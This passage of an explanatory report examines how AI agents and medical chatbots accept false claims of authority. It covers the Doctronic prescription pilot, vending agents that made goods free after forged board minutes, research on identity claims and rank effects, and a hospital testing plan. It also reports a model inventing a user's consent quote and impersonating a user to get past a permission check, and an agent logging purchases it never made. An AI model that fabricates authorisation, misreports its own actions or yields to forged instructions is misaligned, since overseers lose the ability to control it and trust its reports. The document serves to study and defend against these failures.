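The office argued that a strict requirement would add little safety, partly because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring current laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list. This weakens its argument, although the office also had a good reason to worry about access. By one estimate it cited, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and they may have no records to retrieve.

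Several of the other proposals would also help against false claims, though the office made them for other reasons. It wanted Doctronic to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Nothing a user pasted into the conversation could then put the drug back. The office also wanted patients on blood thinners to see a physician after about 90 days and twice a year after that. A physician who examines the patient doesn't have to rely on the chatbot's note.

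The office also proposed that Doctronic ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal and send the case to a physician if any answer is positive. A fake notice saying that bruising is now harmless would have no effect if ordinary software applies this rule, but it might persuade the language model to ignore the patient's answer if the model applies it.

Doctronic had told Nolan that it carried malpractice insurance covering its AI, but its terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice." They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. These changes would give Doctronic a stronger financial reason to find out whether false statements can mislead its AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set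 of slides for the medical board, lists clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot.

### Where the pilot stands

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and Doctronic expected to fully automate refills soon. The company's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medical devices. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Decisions about further testing therefore rest mainly with Utah.

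Doctronic was still one of the state's active pilots on 9 October, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Its original 12-month term ended later that month. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear whether the state granted one.

Utah has also extended AI prescribing beyond renewals. On 5 October, it approved an AI system from another company, Nolla Health, to write first prescriptions for acne, with physician oversight in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Comparison with the earlier prescription would probably have stopped the doubled dose of amlodipine, but a first prescription has no earlier one to compare. A test with false notices would therefore be even more useful for this system, before physicians reduce their oversight.

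## Forged board papers and an AI agent running a shop

Doctronic could argue that its chatbot's words didn't change a prescription, but Claudius could act on what it was told. It was an agent, meaning a model that can take actions through software, and it ran a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal in late 2025. Claudius set the prices itself, so anyone who convinced it that the company had ordered free snacks got them for free.

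Anthropic organised the trial to see what an agent would do with money, autonomy and human colleagues. The agent, Claudius, ran on Anthropic's model Claude, and the start-up Andon Labs built the system. According to The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), the machine was a cabinet and a fridge with a touch screen for payments, and a reporter stocked it by hand. Claudius had $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. Nearly 70 journalists could message it in the chat app Slack to request products or haggle.

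### An invented rule, then an invented board

Claudius first ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a person had to approve its purchases. It was strict at the start and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions, but it gave way as more journalists joined. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with it before it announced a two-hour giveaway. Then a colleague told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging. He had made up the rule, and it had no obvious connection with prices, but Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time it bought the PlayStation and a live fish, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

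After a week, Anthropic switched to a newer setup. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, could place orders of up to $80 without approval, and reported to another agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. For a while it refused discounts. Then the reporter who had talked it into the giveaway produced a forged company document and forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit.

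Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes looked fabricated and seemed to be an attempt at fraud. Seymour replied that it would keep its authority unless a board member confirmed the meeting. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything became free again.

### Who could change the rules

The forged minutes were a claim of authority that served as an instruction. A shop's owner is entitled to order free snacks, but the agents relied on a customer's document to decide who ran the business and whether it had to make money.

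They had no trusted channel that could settle the question. Customers' requests, jokes and supposed company orders all arrived through the same chat. Seymour was right to ask for confirmation, but it asked people whom the forged minutes had apparently named as board members. One of them seems to have been the journalist who had invented the company rule. If he had confirmed the meeting, that would have shown only that he was willing to go along with the deception.

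Anthropic or Andon Labs could have given the system a list, which customers couldn't edit, of the people allowed to change its rules, and a separate way for those people to send instructions. *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (Duet, 2026) argues that agents lack the unspoken limits human employees bring to a job, so an organisation has to set an agent's permissions from outside and write them down.

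Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar failure in the company's offices, where Claudius also ran a shop. During a vote on a name for the chief-executive agent, an employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion. Claudius believed this, then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that a member of staff had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to retake control and give the post to Seymour.

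An agent that ignored everything its customers told it about rules would fail in other ways. Claudius and Seymour were about to agree a contract on the future price of onions when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. The employee was right, and Seymour cancelled the deal. Claudius could have checked that claim with its web browser, but it couldn't have looked up who sat on the board of a newsroom vending machine.

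### Why the agents gave in

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, had filled up. As instructions and conversations pile up, a model can lose track of its goals and limits. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the trial, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic offers the public.

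A full context window or simple persistence could explain equally well why the agents doubted the minutes at first and gave way later. In the MED-STRESS test of medical questions, GPT-4o abandoned most of its correct answers within three rounds of pressure, far too few to fill a context window. Testers could separate the two explanations by presenting the same forged minutes to a freshly started agent and to one with weeks of message history.

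Anthropic puts more weight on training. It suspects that Claudius made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice because models learn to be helpful. It had not added any new defences against manipulation for the later setup. The changes that helped most were better instructions and compulsory procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. These improved how Claudius ran the shop, but they don't specify whose orders it should follow.

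### Accepting an identity without granting authority

Believing someone's claim to a position is a different failure from giving that person more power. Abbas and Xu (2026) measured the two separately in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*. They recorded whether a model rejected a user's unsupported claim to have helped develop it, whether it later treated the user as a developer, and whether this changed what the user could obtain.

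ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral all rejected the user's claim to be a developer when it was first made without support. Some accepted it later in the conversation, still without outside proof. But when Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether being a developer gave the user additional access, both said it didn't. A single pass-or-fail score would not distinguish accepting a false identity from granting extra access because of it.

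The result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers tested access mainly by asking the models about it, and the models had no tools to misuse. An agent's statements about its limits are poor evidence of what it will do. Seymour, for example, declared that it still had its authority and then gave it up. Abbas and Xu also ran Llama 3.2 on their own computer. After accepting the false identity, it refused actual requests for passwords and server addresses, though it presumably had none to give. The paper reports one outcome per model, not a rate over repeated conversations, so another attempt might go differently.

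The same scheme works for the forged minutes once it includes the agents' actions.

| What the tester records | Result in the newsroom |
|---|---|
| Did the agents question the claim? | Yes, Claudius called it an apparent fraud |
| Did they later treat it as true? | Yes, Seymour accepted the board's decision |
| Did this give the customer more power? | Yes, the customer's document overrode the chief executive |
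| What happened in the shop? | Everything became free |

A tester who graded only Claudius's warning would have recorded a success.

Abbas and Xu point out that a false identity becomes more dangerous if the agent writes it into its memory, because the agent can later treat it as an established fact. They recommend keeping a record that the model can read but not change, showing who vouched for each role and when that approval expires. The software would check this record before any sensitive action, regardless of what the model had concluded.

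### Scoring what the agent did

An agent's reports can't replace a check of its actions. Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* how about 25 journalists at Fortune tried out Vendo, a later agent from Andon Labs. While handling dozens of requests at once, Vendo noted purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the event. For a shop, the price on the touch screen, the supplier's order confirmation and the bank statement are better evidence than the agent's notes.

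Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores models by how much money they have in the bank after running a simulated vending business for a year. That balance would include losses from a forged order, even if the model had discussed the order sensibly. But a single total can't show which decision caused a loss, and a profitable agent could obey a forged order and still finish near the top. A test of authority claims should therefore also log each price change, purchase and refund, along with the message that led to it.

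The timing of checks also matters. If an agent drops its prices at noon and restores them at one, a tester who looks only at the end of the day will miss the failure, even though customers may have emptied the fridge in that hour. Some actions can't be reversed. The Wall Street Journal returned the PlayStation, but an agent that had paid a fraudulent supplier might not get the money back.

### A boss that trusts the same document

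Anthropic added Seymour, an AI chief executive, partly to stop Claudius giving things away. In Anthropic's offices, discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of Seymour, and that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

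Suppose two agents each accept a forged order with probability *p*, and the order takes effect only if both accept it. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the order succeeds with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two agents each accept 10% of forgeries and their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that both accept a given forgery is 1%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.8, the probability is 8.2%, so adding the second agent helps very little.

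Using another company's model as the checker might lower the correlation, but it wouldn't solve the problem if both models read the same forged minutes and had nothing to compare them with. A simple program that looked up the sender in a list of authorised people would be a better check than a very capable model without the list.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes oversight agents that run alongside its vending agents because people can't review everything those agents write and do. An overseer could catch a forged board order if it raised an alarm whenever prices fell to zero, but if it judged the vending agent's explanation instead, it might accept the order too.

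### Rank between agents

Giving agents different ranks may add another weakness. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had pairs of agents act out 14 unequal relationships, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent made a request from a public benchmark that a model should refuse. The requester had the higher rank in half of the tests and the lower rank in the other half. The table shows how often the other agent complied.

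| Model | Lower-ranking requester | Higher-ranking requester |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

All six models complied more often when the request came from a higher authority, but only by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. A judge model graded the replies, and people agreed with its grades only about four times in five. If the judge's mistakes differed even slightly between the two conditions, they could explain much of the gap.

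Having the principal ask the teacher, instead of the reverse, also changed two things at once, since it raised the requester's rank and lowered the rank of the agent answering. An agent playing a teacher might be more obliging to everyone. Testers could check this by having another teacher make the same request.

Vijjini and colleagues conclude that the effect shrinks in larger models. Their comparison of model sizes supports this, with a gap of 1.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B, but their main results show a gap of 2.1 points for the same model, slightly larger than for the 8B version. Instructing the agents to show no such effect reduced GPT-5's compliance to 0.2% for lower-ranking requesters and 0.3% for higher-ranking ones, but Qwen 2.5 7B still complied 6.0% and 8.2% of the time. GPT-5 had become stricter with everyone, and the experiment included no legitimate requests, so it could not measure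 over-refusal.

Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, suggests that a user might weaken a model's safeguards by claiming to be a judge or a doctor. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers assigned the ranks in the agents' instructions and no agent had a reason to doubt them. For a business that runs several agents, the more direct lesson is not to have an agent check its own superior's orders.

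### What a newsroom prank can establish

In the newsroom trial, a forged document was followed by a real change in prices. The trial can't show how often this would happen, or how much the board's supposed authority contributed. Claudius had already agreed to a giveaway after a long conversation that involved no company rule or board, so persistence alone might have worked again. The model, the instructions and the management all changed between the two setups, and dozens of people were trying different tricks at the same time. The stakes were also only snacks, and the participants faced no risk, so a real fraudster might try harder or give up sooner.

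A matched test would start copies of the shop with the same stock and message history. In one copy, a customer would only ask for free goods. In a second, the customer would make the same request and attach the forged board minutes. In a third, the customer would instead attach equally long minutes from the newsroom's book club, which has no authority over prices. The testers would compare the prices and orders that followed. They would also send a genuine instruction from the owner through a trusted channel.

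Later evidence is mixed. At Fortune, an editor gave Vendo a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and presented a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it, but Lichtenberg mentions the letter among requests for firearms and marijuana, which Vendo was refusing anyway. If the letter concerned similar goods, the refusal is weak evidence of whether a forged order to cut prices would work.

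The stakes have grown since the trial, because Andon Labs now has an agent called Luna managing a shop in San Francisco. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that it had forgotten the policy it wrote. An agent that loses track of its own rules might accept a forged replacement, and somebody could lose their job as a result. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and has said that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, so a person should be able to check the rule before a dismissal takes effect.

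## From test results to a deployment decision

Suppose a hospital is about to buy a medication assistant and has to decide whether to switch it on, and with what limits. It would answer staff questions about drugs, draft changes to patients' orders, and show or hide safety warnings according to notices from the hospital's pharmacy committee. Staff would often tell it what a consultant thinks or what the committee has decided, and some of those claims would be false.

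### Ranking the harms

No test can cover everything, so the hospital's pharmacists start by listing what could go wrong. For each failure, they judge how badly it could hurt a patient, whether staff could undo it, and whether anyone would notice in time.

| Failure | Severity | Can staff undo it? | Would anyone notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hides an interaction warning because of a forged committee notice | High, and for many patients at once | Only for patients who haven't yet taken the drugs | Unlikely |
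| It tells a visitor in crisis how much of a drug is fatal | Possibly fatal | No | Unlikely |
| It recommends an overdose because "the consultant says so" | High | Sometimes, with an antidote | Perhaps, if the nurse checks the label |
| It refuses to tell a pharmacist at what dose a drug becomes toxic | Moderate | Usually, she can phone a poisons centre | Yes, at once |

The missing warning deserves more testing than the overdose, even though the overdose is the most obvious danger, because a nurse can check a dose against the label but has no similar way to spot an omitted warning. The refusal is the lowest priority for testing, although frequent refusals could push staff towards public chatbots that the hospital doesn't control.

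### Writing and grading the cases

To test for the overdose, the testers cite a consultant's recommendation as evidence for a wrong dose. They choose a dose that a tired doctor might confuse with the right one, such as a whole day's amount given at once. The claim should report the consultant's opinion instead of having the user say "I am a consultant", because reported opinions misled models much more in Seo's tests. Some versions should also give a reason for the dose, since made-up reasons overturned far more of GPT-4o's correct answers than titles did.

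In the fatal dose case, the user says she is a pharmacist and asks for the dose, so the claim serves as permission. In the warning case, the user pastes in a forged notice from the committee, which serves as an instruction. Testers also run each case without a claim and with an irrelevant identity, as in any matched test.

The hospital also needs test cases in which the claim is true. In some, the consultant should correct a dose that the assistant got wrong. Genuine committee notices should come through the committee's own account and forged ones through the chat, so that the assistant can tell them apart. For toxic doses, the testers send the same request once from a pharmacist's account and once from a guest session. If both get the figure, the login isn't restricting who can see it.

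Two clinical pharmacists then grade every output separately, without knowing which version produced it, and a third settles disagreements. A phrase such as "as your consultant suggests" would reveal the version, so someone has to remove such phrases before grading. The pharmacists judge what would happen to the patient if staff acted on the output, so a wrong dose counts as a failure even if a polite warning comes before it.

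### Testing the product the hospital will use

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested the model, with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It illustrates how misleading a test of the model alone can be. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages, with and without the standing instructions it uses on claude.ai. The table gives the share of replies that didn't help with the harm.

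| Model | Bare model | With the website's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

A buyer comparing the bare models would choose Opus 5, but one comparing them on the website would choose Fable 5.1. The website's instructions cut Fable's harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47%, while refusals of benign requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%. A hospital that builds its assistant on the bare model doesn't get those instructions, so it has to write and test its own. The website figures also exclude the effect of the real-time checks that Anthropic runs in production, because it switched them off for the tests.

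The hospital's testers therefore need a copy of the whole system, including the staff login, the drug database, the software that limits doses, and a pharmacist who approves orders. They use fictional patients and record, for each case, whether the model accepted the false claim and which other safeguard, if any, stopped the error.

### Six chatbots and ninety requests

Products can differ widely in how well they resist misuse. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested six public chatbots in November 2025 by sending each the same 90 requests for false health claims presented as fact, such as that vaccines cause autism. Thirty requests asked directly, thirty had the chatbot play a character, and thirty asked for fiction. The table shows how many requests produced disinformation.

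| Chatbot and model | Direct (of 30) | In character (of 30) | Fiction (of 30) | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude, Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok, Grok 4 | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 |
| Gemini, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Copilot, GPT-5 | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 |
| Meta AI, Llama 4 | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 |

A tester who used only direct requests would have rated Gemini as highly as ChatGPT and Claude. Copilot and ChatGPT ran closely related OpenAI models, but Copilot produced disinformation 60 times and ChatGPT never did. The difference could come from the slightly newer model or from how Microsoft built Copilot. Either way, a buyer would have learned little about the product from the model's name.

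The study didn't test any request both with and without an expert's backing, so it doesn't measure the effect of authority claims. It also covered only six topics, in English.

Modi and colleagues compared their results with a similar test from 2023. ChatGPT and Gemini had improved, from sometimes complying with direct requests to refusing all of them. Copilot had worsened, from refusing every direct request to complying with almost half.

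A hospital's test results can go out of date just as easily. Its contract should require the supplier to announce every change to the model, instructions or tools, and the hospital should rerun its test cases after each change. It should also add new ones, because a developer may have trained the model on the old ones. Updates come quickly. The system card for Mythos 5.1 is from September 2026, and by October Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) already listed Mythos 5.2.

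### What 300 trials without a failure can support

Suppose the assistant gets through 300 independent trials with false claims and never fails. A product that fails 1% of the time would manage this with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, the hospital can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%. The model could still fail up to about 100 times in 10,000 similar uses. When no trial fails, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of trials. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

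"Similar uses" means conversations that contain such a false claim. If one conversation in a hundred does, those 100 failures would be spread over a million conversations.

For potentially fatal harms, the hospital might want to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000. This would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, far more than its pharmacists could grade. For the worst harms, it makes more sense to add a safeguard that works even when the model is fooled, such as software that rejects any dose above a fixed limit. Engineers can check that rule directly instead of estimating how often it fails.

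### Reworded prompts and persistent attackers

Writing 300 different situations is hard work, and it is tempting to write 30 and reword each one ten times. But a model that accepts a forged note about warfarin in one wording will probably accept it in another, so the ten results tell the tester less than ten different situations would. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

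*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of trials, *m* the number of wordings per situation, and ρ the correlation between results for the same situation. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. If all ten wordings of a situation always give the same result, ρ is 1, the trials are equivalent to only 30, and the limit is almost 10%. When no trial fails, the results contain no information about ρ, so the hospital has to estimate it from earlier tests or assume that it is 1.

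The same problem affects developers' tests. In a new test of whether models help with online influence campaigns, Anthropic generated 10 conversations from each of 16 scenarios. For a model that behaved well in all 160, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2% if the conversations were independent, but 17% if conversations from the same scenario always had the same result.

These limits also hold only if real false claims resemble the tester's. Honest mistakes may resemble them, but an attacker keeps looking for a version that works. To imitate this, Anthropic runs a security test in which another model plays the attacker. The attacking model can make 400 calls, learns when a safeguard blocks it, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

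People also adapt their methods. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working cyberattacks out of Fable 5.1. They never got one from that model alone, but in four sessions they got one by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical parts. A tester who sent each request once, in full, would have missed this method.

The hospital could similarly give a few staff a week with the test copy and ask them to get a wrong dose into a patient's order by any means. They should report how many hours and attempts it took. The percentage of attempts that succeeded would mean little, since the staff would abandon methods that fail and repeat those that work.

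### What developers and regulators provide

Anthropic's September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 "accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5". This finding comes from an automated audit in which one model probed another in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a judge model scored the results. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, so a hospital can't convert them into a failure rate for forged notes. Anthropic's reviewers also thought Mythos 5.1 somewhat more likely than Mythos 5 to accept framings that make a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic exercise. Both findings are good reasons for a buyer to run its own test.

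Outside reviewers have begun to examine system cards, but their reviews can't replace testing. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, but did not evaluate the models directly.

Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules it has to meet. Both concentrate on catastrophic or systemic risks, such as help with weapons, so a developer could satisfy them with a model that treats any note with a consultant's signature as genuine. Medical oversight doesn't necessarily cover this weakness either. Utah's officials vouched for Doctronic's safeguards without publishing a test of them against fake notices.

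Developers' terms can add a requirement. For example, TechTarget reports that Anthropic's usage policy treats diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses and requires organisations to involve a qualified person.

### What a claimed credential is worth

Suppose the supplier also offers the assistant to the public on a free website. Of its users, 2% are clinicians, and 80% of those say so. Another 1% of everyone else falsely say that they are clinicians. The probability that someone who makes the claim is genuine is

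*p* = (0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.62

If 10% of the others make the claim instead of 1%, *p* falls to 0.14. The 10% figure is more realistic once people learn that the claim gets them better answers. A policy of trusting the claim could therefore work well in a trial and fail a few months later, even if the model hasn't changed.

Whether to help also depends on what is at stake. Let the benefit be what a genuine clinician gains from the fuller answer, compared with the one that anyone would get, and let the harm be the average harm from giving it to an impostor. Helping is worthwhile when

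*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm

This holds if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit when *p* is 0.62, or less than about a sixth of the benefit when *p* is 0.14.

Most people who falsely claim to be clinicians are probably students, carers or simply curious, but a few harmful cases can still make the average harm large. Suppose one in 500 false claimants would use the fuller answer to hurt themselves or someone else, and that this harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit to a genuine clinician. The average harm per false claimant would then be twice the benefit per genuine one, so the website may need to withhold the fuller answer even when most claimants are genuine.

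The same sentence is much more likely to be true on a ward. If 95% of the people at the hospital's computers are clinicians, *p* is about 0.99 even if a tenth of the others lie. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the computer's location. A visitor at an unlocked terminal would be trusted just as much, so the hospital still needs the login.

### Verified access and who it leaves out

An outside check can also raise *p* on the website. If 70% of clinicians complete the check, and one in 10,000 other people passes it with stolen or borrowed credentials, more than 99% of those admitted are genuine. The other 30% of clinicians get only what the public gets.

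Several developers now run such schemes. OpenAI runs one for security work, on the principle that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a free version of ChatGPT for physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. An applicant gives her national provider number, and an outside company verifies her licence. She then gets medical search with citations, and tools for drafting notes and letters, so the scheme gives access to a specialised product more than to dangerous information. The list of eligible professions doesn't include ordinary ward nurses, who give patients most of their drugs.

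Anthropic offers security researchers three levels of access to help that its models otherwise refuse. The levels range from defensive work, such as analysing malware, to authorised attacks on critical infrastructure. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level. They need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data, except some organisations that already have an exemption. Testing firms that want the second level can show a recognised accreditation. A small firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide recent evidence of its work.

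OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals undergo a government ID check, bank-style identity checks, and an assessment of signals such as device health. According to OpenAI's help page, they also need a paid plan and a physical security key. The programme excludes people under 18 and isn't available in every region.

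Verification mistakes can be hard to correct. OpenAI admits that a technical error in its verification process led it to remove some people's access. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. Its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing the ID check and still being turned down, although Anthropic's programme had accepted them immediately. This is one person's account, and the cause is unclear.

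Biologists face stricter rules. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, which must prove the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe research that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* covers a family of specialised models with two levels of access, each with its own biological safeguards. University labs in the United States can apply through their lead researcher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply since September. Even a skilled biologist seems unable to join either programme without an institution.

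These schemes also tie sensitive questions to a real name. A doctor who is worried about her own opioid use may not want to ask about it from an account linked to her licence. A hospital already knows who its staff are, so a login takes away little of their privacy, provided that managers can't browse their questions.

Verification also does nothing about false evidence, since a nurse with a genuine login can still paste in a forged notice that she believes.

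### Choosing what to release

Besides verified access, the hospital has several other options, and it can choose a different one for each task.

| Decision | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release without extra limits | Failures are rare, minor and easy to undo | Depends entirely on how realistic the test was |
| Answer everyone equally | The answer is acceptable for anyone likely to ask | Experts may get less detail than they need |
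| Restrict topics | A few subjects carry most of the danger | Blocks staff with legitimate questions |
| Require human approval | The action can wait, and a person can judge it | Reviewers get tired, or trust the assistant's summary |
| Check trusted sources | A register or database has the answer | Can't confirm what a consultant said at the bedside |
| Use verified access | The danger depends on who is asking | Costs privacy and excludes people without credentials |
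| Withhold | Failures are severe and no other safeguard would stop them | Staff lose the benefit and may use something worse |

Giving every user the same answer is an option that is easy to overlook. If the maximum dose of a common painkiller is printed on the packet, the assistant can tell anyone the dose, and a user gains nothing by falsely claiming to be a pharmacist.

Human approval works only if the model can't supply the approval itself. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model needed a user's explicit consent before a deletion and passed the check with a quotation that the user had never written. In another case, an agent working for Fable 5.1 refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable then started a new agent with a message that began by claiming to be from that user, but an automatic permission check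 blocked the attempt. Such behaviour made up less than 0.01% of the activity that Anthropic monitored, but it shows that an AI system can invent claims of authority as well as be misled by them. In the hospital, the pharmacist should approve each order in separate software that the assistant can't write to, and should see the original prescription next to the assistant's summary.

Suppose the hospital has run its test, with 300 separate situations for each task and a false claim in every one. These results are invented.

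| Task | Model fooled (of 300) | Errors left after all other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Giving toxic doses to a supposed pharmacist | 240 | 0 |
| Drafting changes to orders | 45 | 2 |
| Answering nurses' questions about doses | 45 | 45 |
| Hiding warnings after a committee notice | 9 | 9 |

The model told almost anyone who asked which doses are toxic, but the login stopped every guest session before the answer appeared. The hospital can let logged-in pharmacists and doctors use the model for this task after the testers have also tried to get around the login.

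Dose limits and the approving pharmacist caught all but two of the errors in draft orders. With two failures in 300, the true failure rate could be about 2%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often staff today miss the same false opinion when a colleague passes it on by telephone. The hospital could measure this with the same cases, and might find that the assistant is no worse.

The model accepted false claims just as often when nurses asked about doses, but these answers went straight to the nurse and nothing caught the errors. The hospital could have the software show the dose from its drug database next to each of these answers, then repeat the test with both false and true claims.

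Forged notices fooled the model least often, in 3% of cases. But each of those errors would hide a warning from everyone who prescribes the drug, and no other check would catch the error. The hospital therefore has the pharmacy committee's staff change the warnings instead of the assistant.
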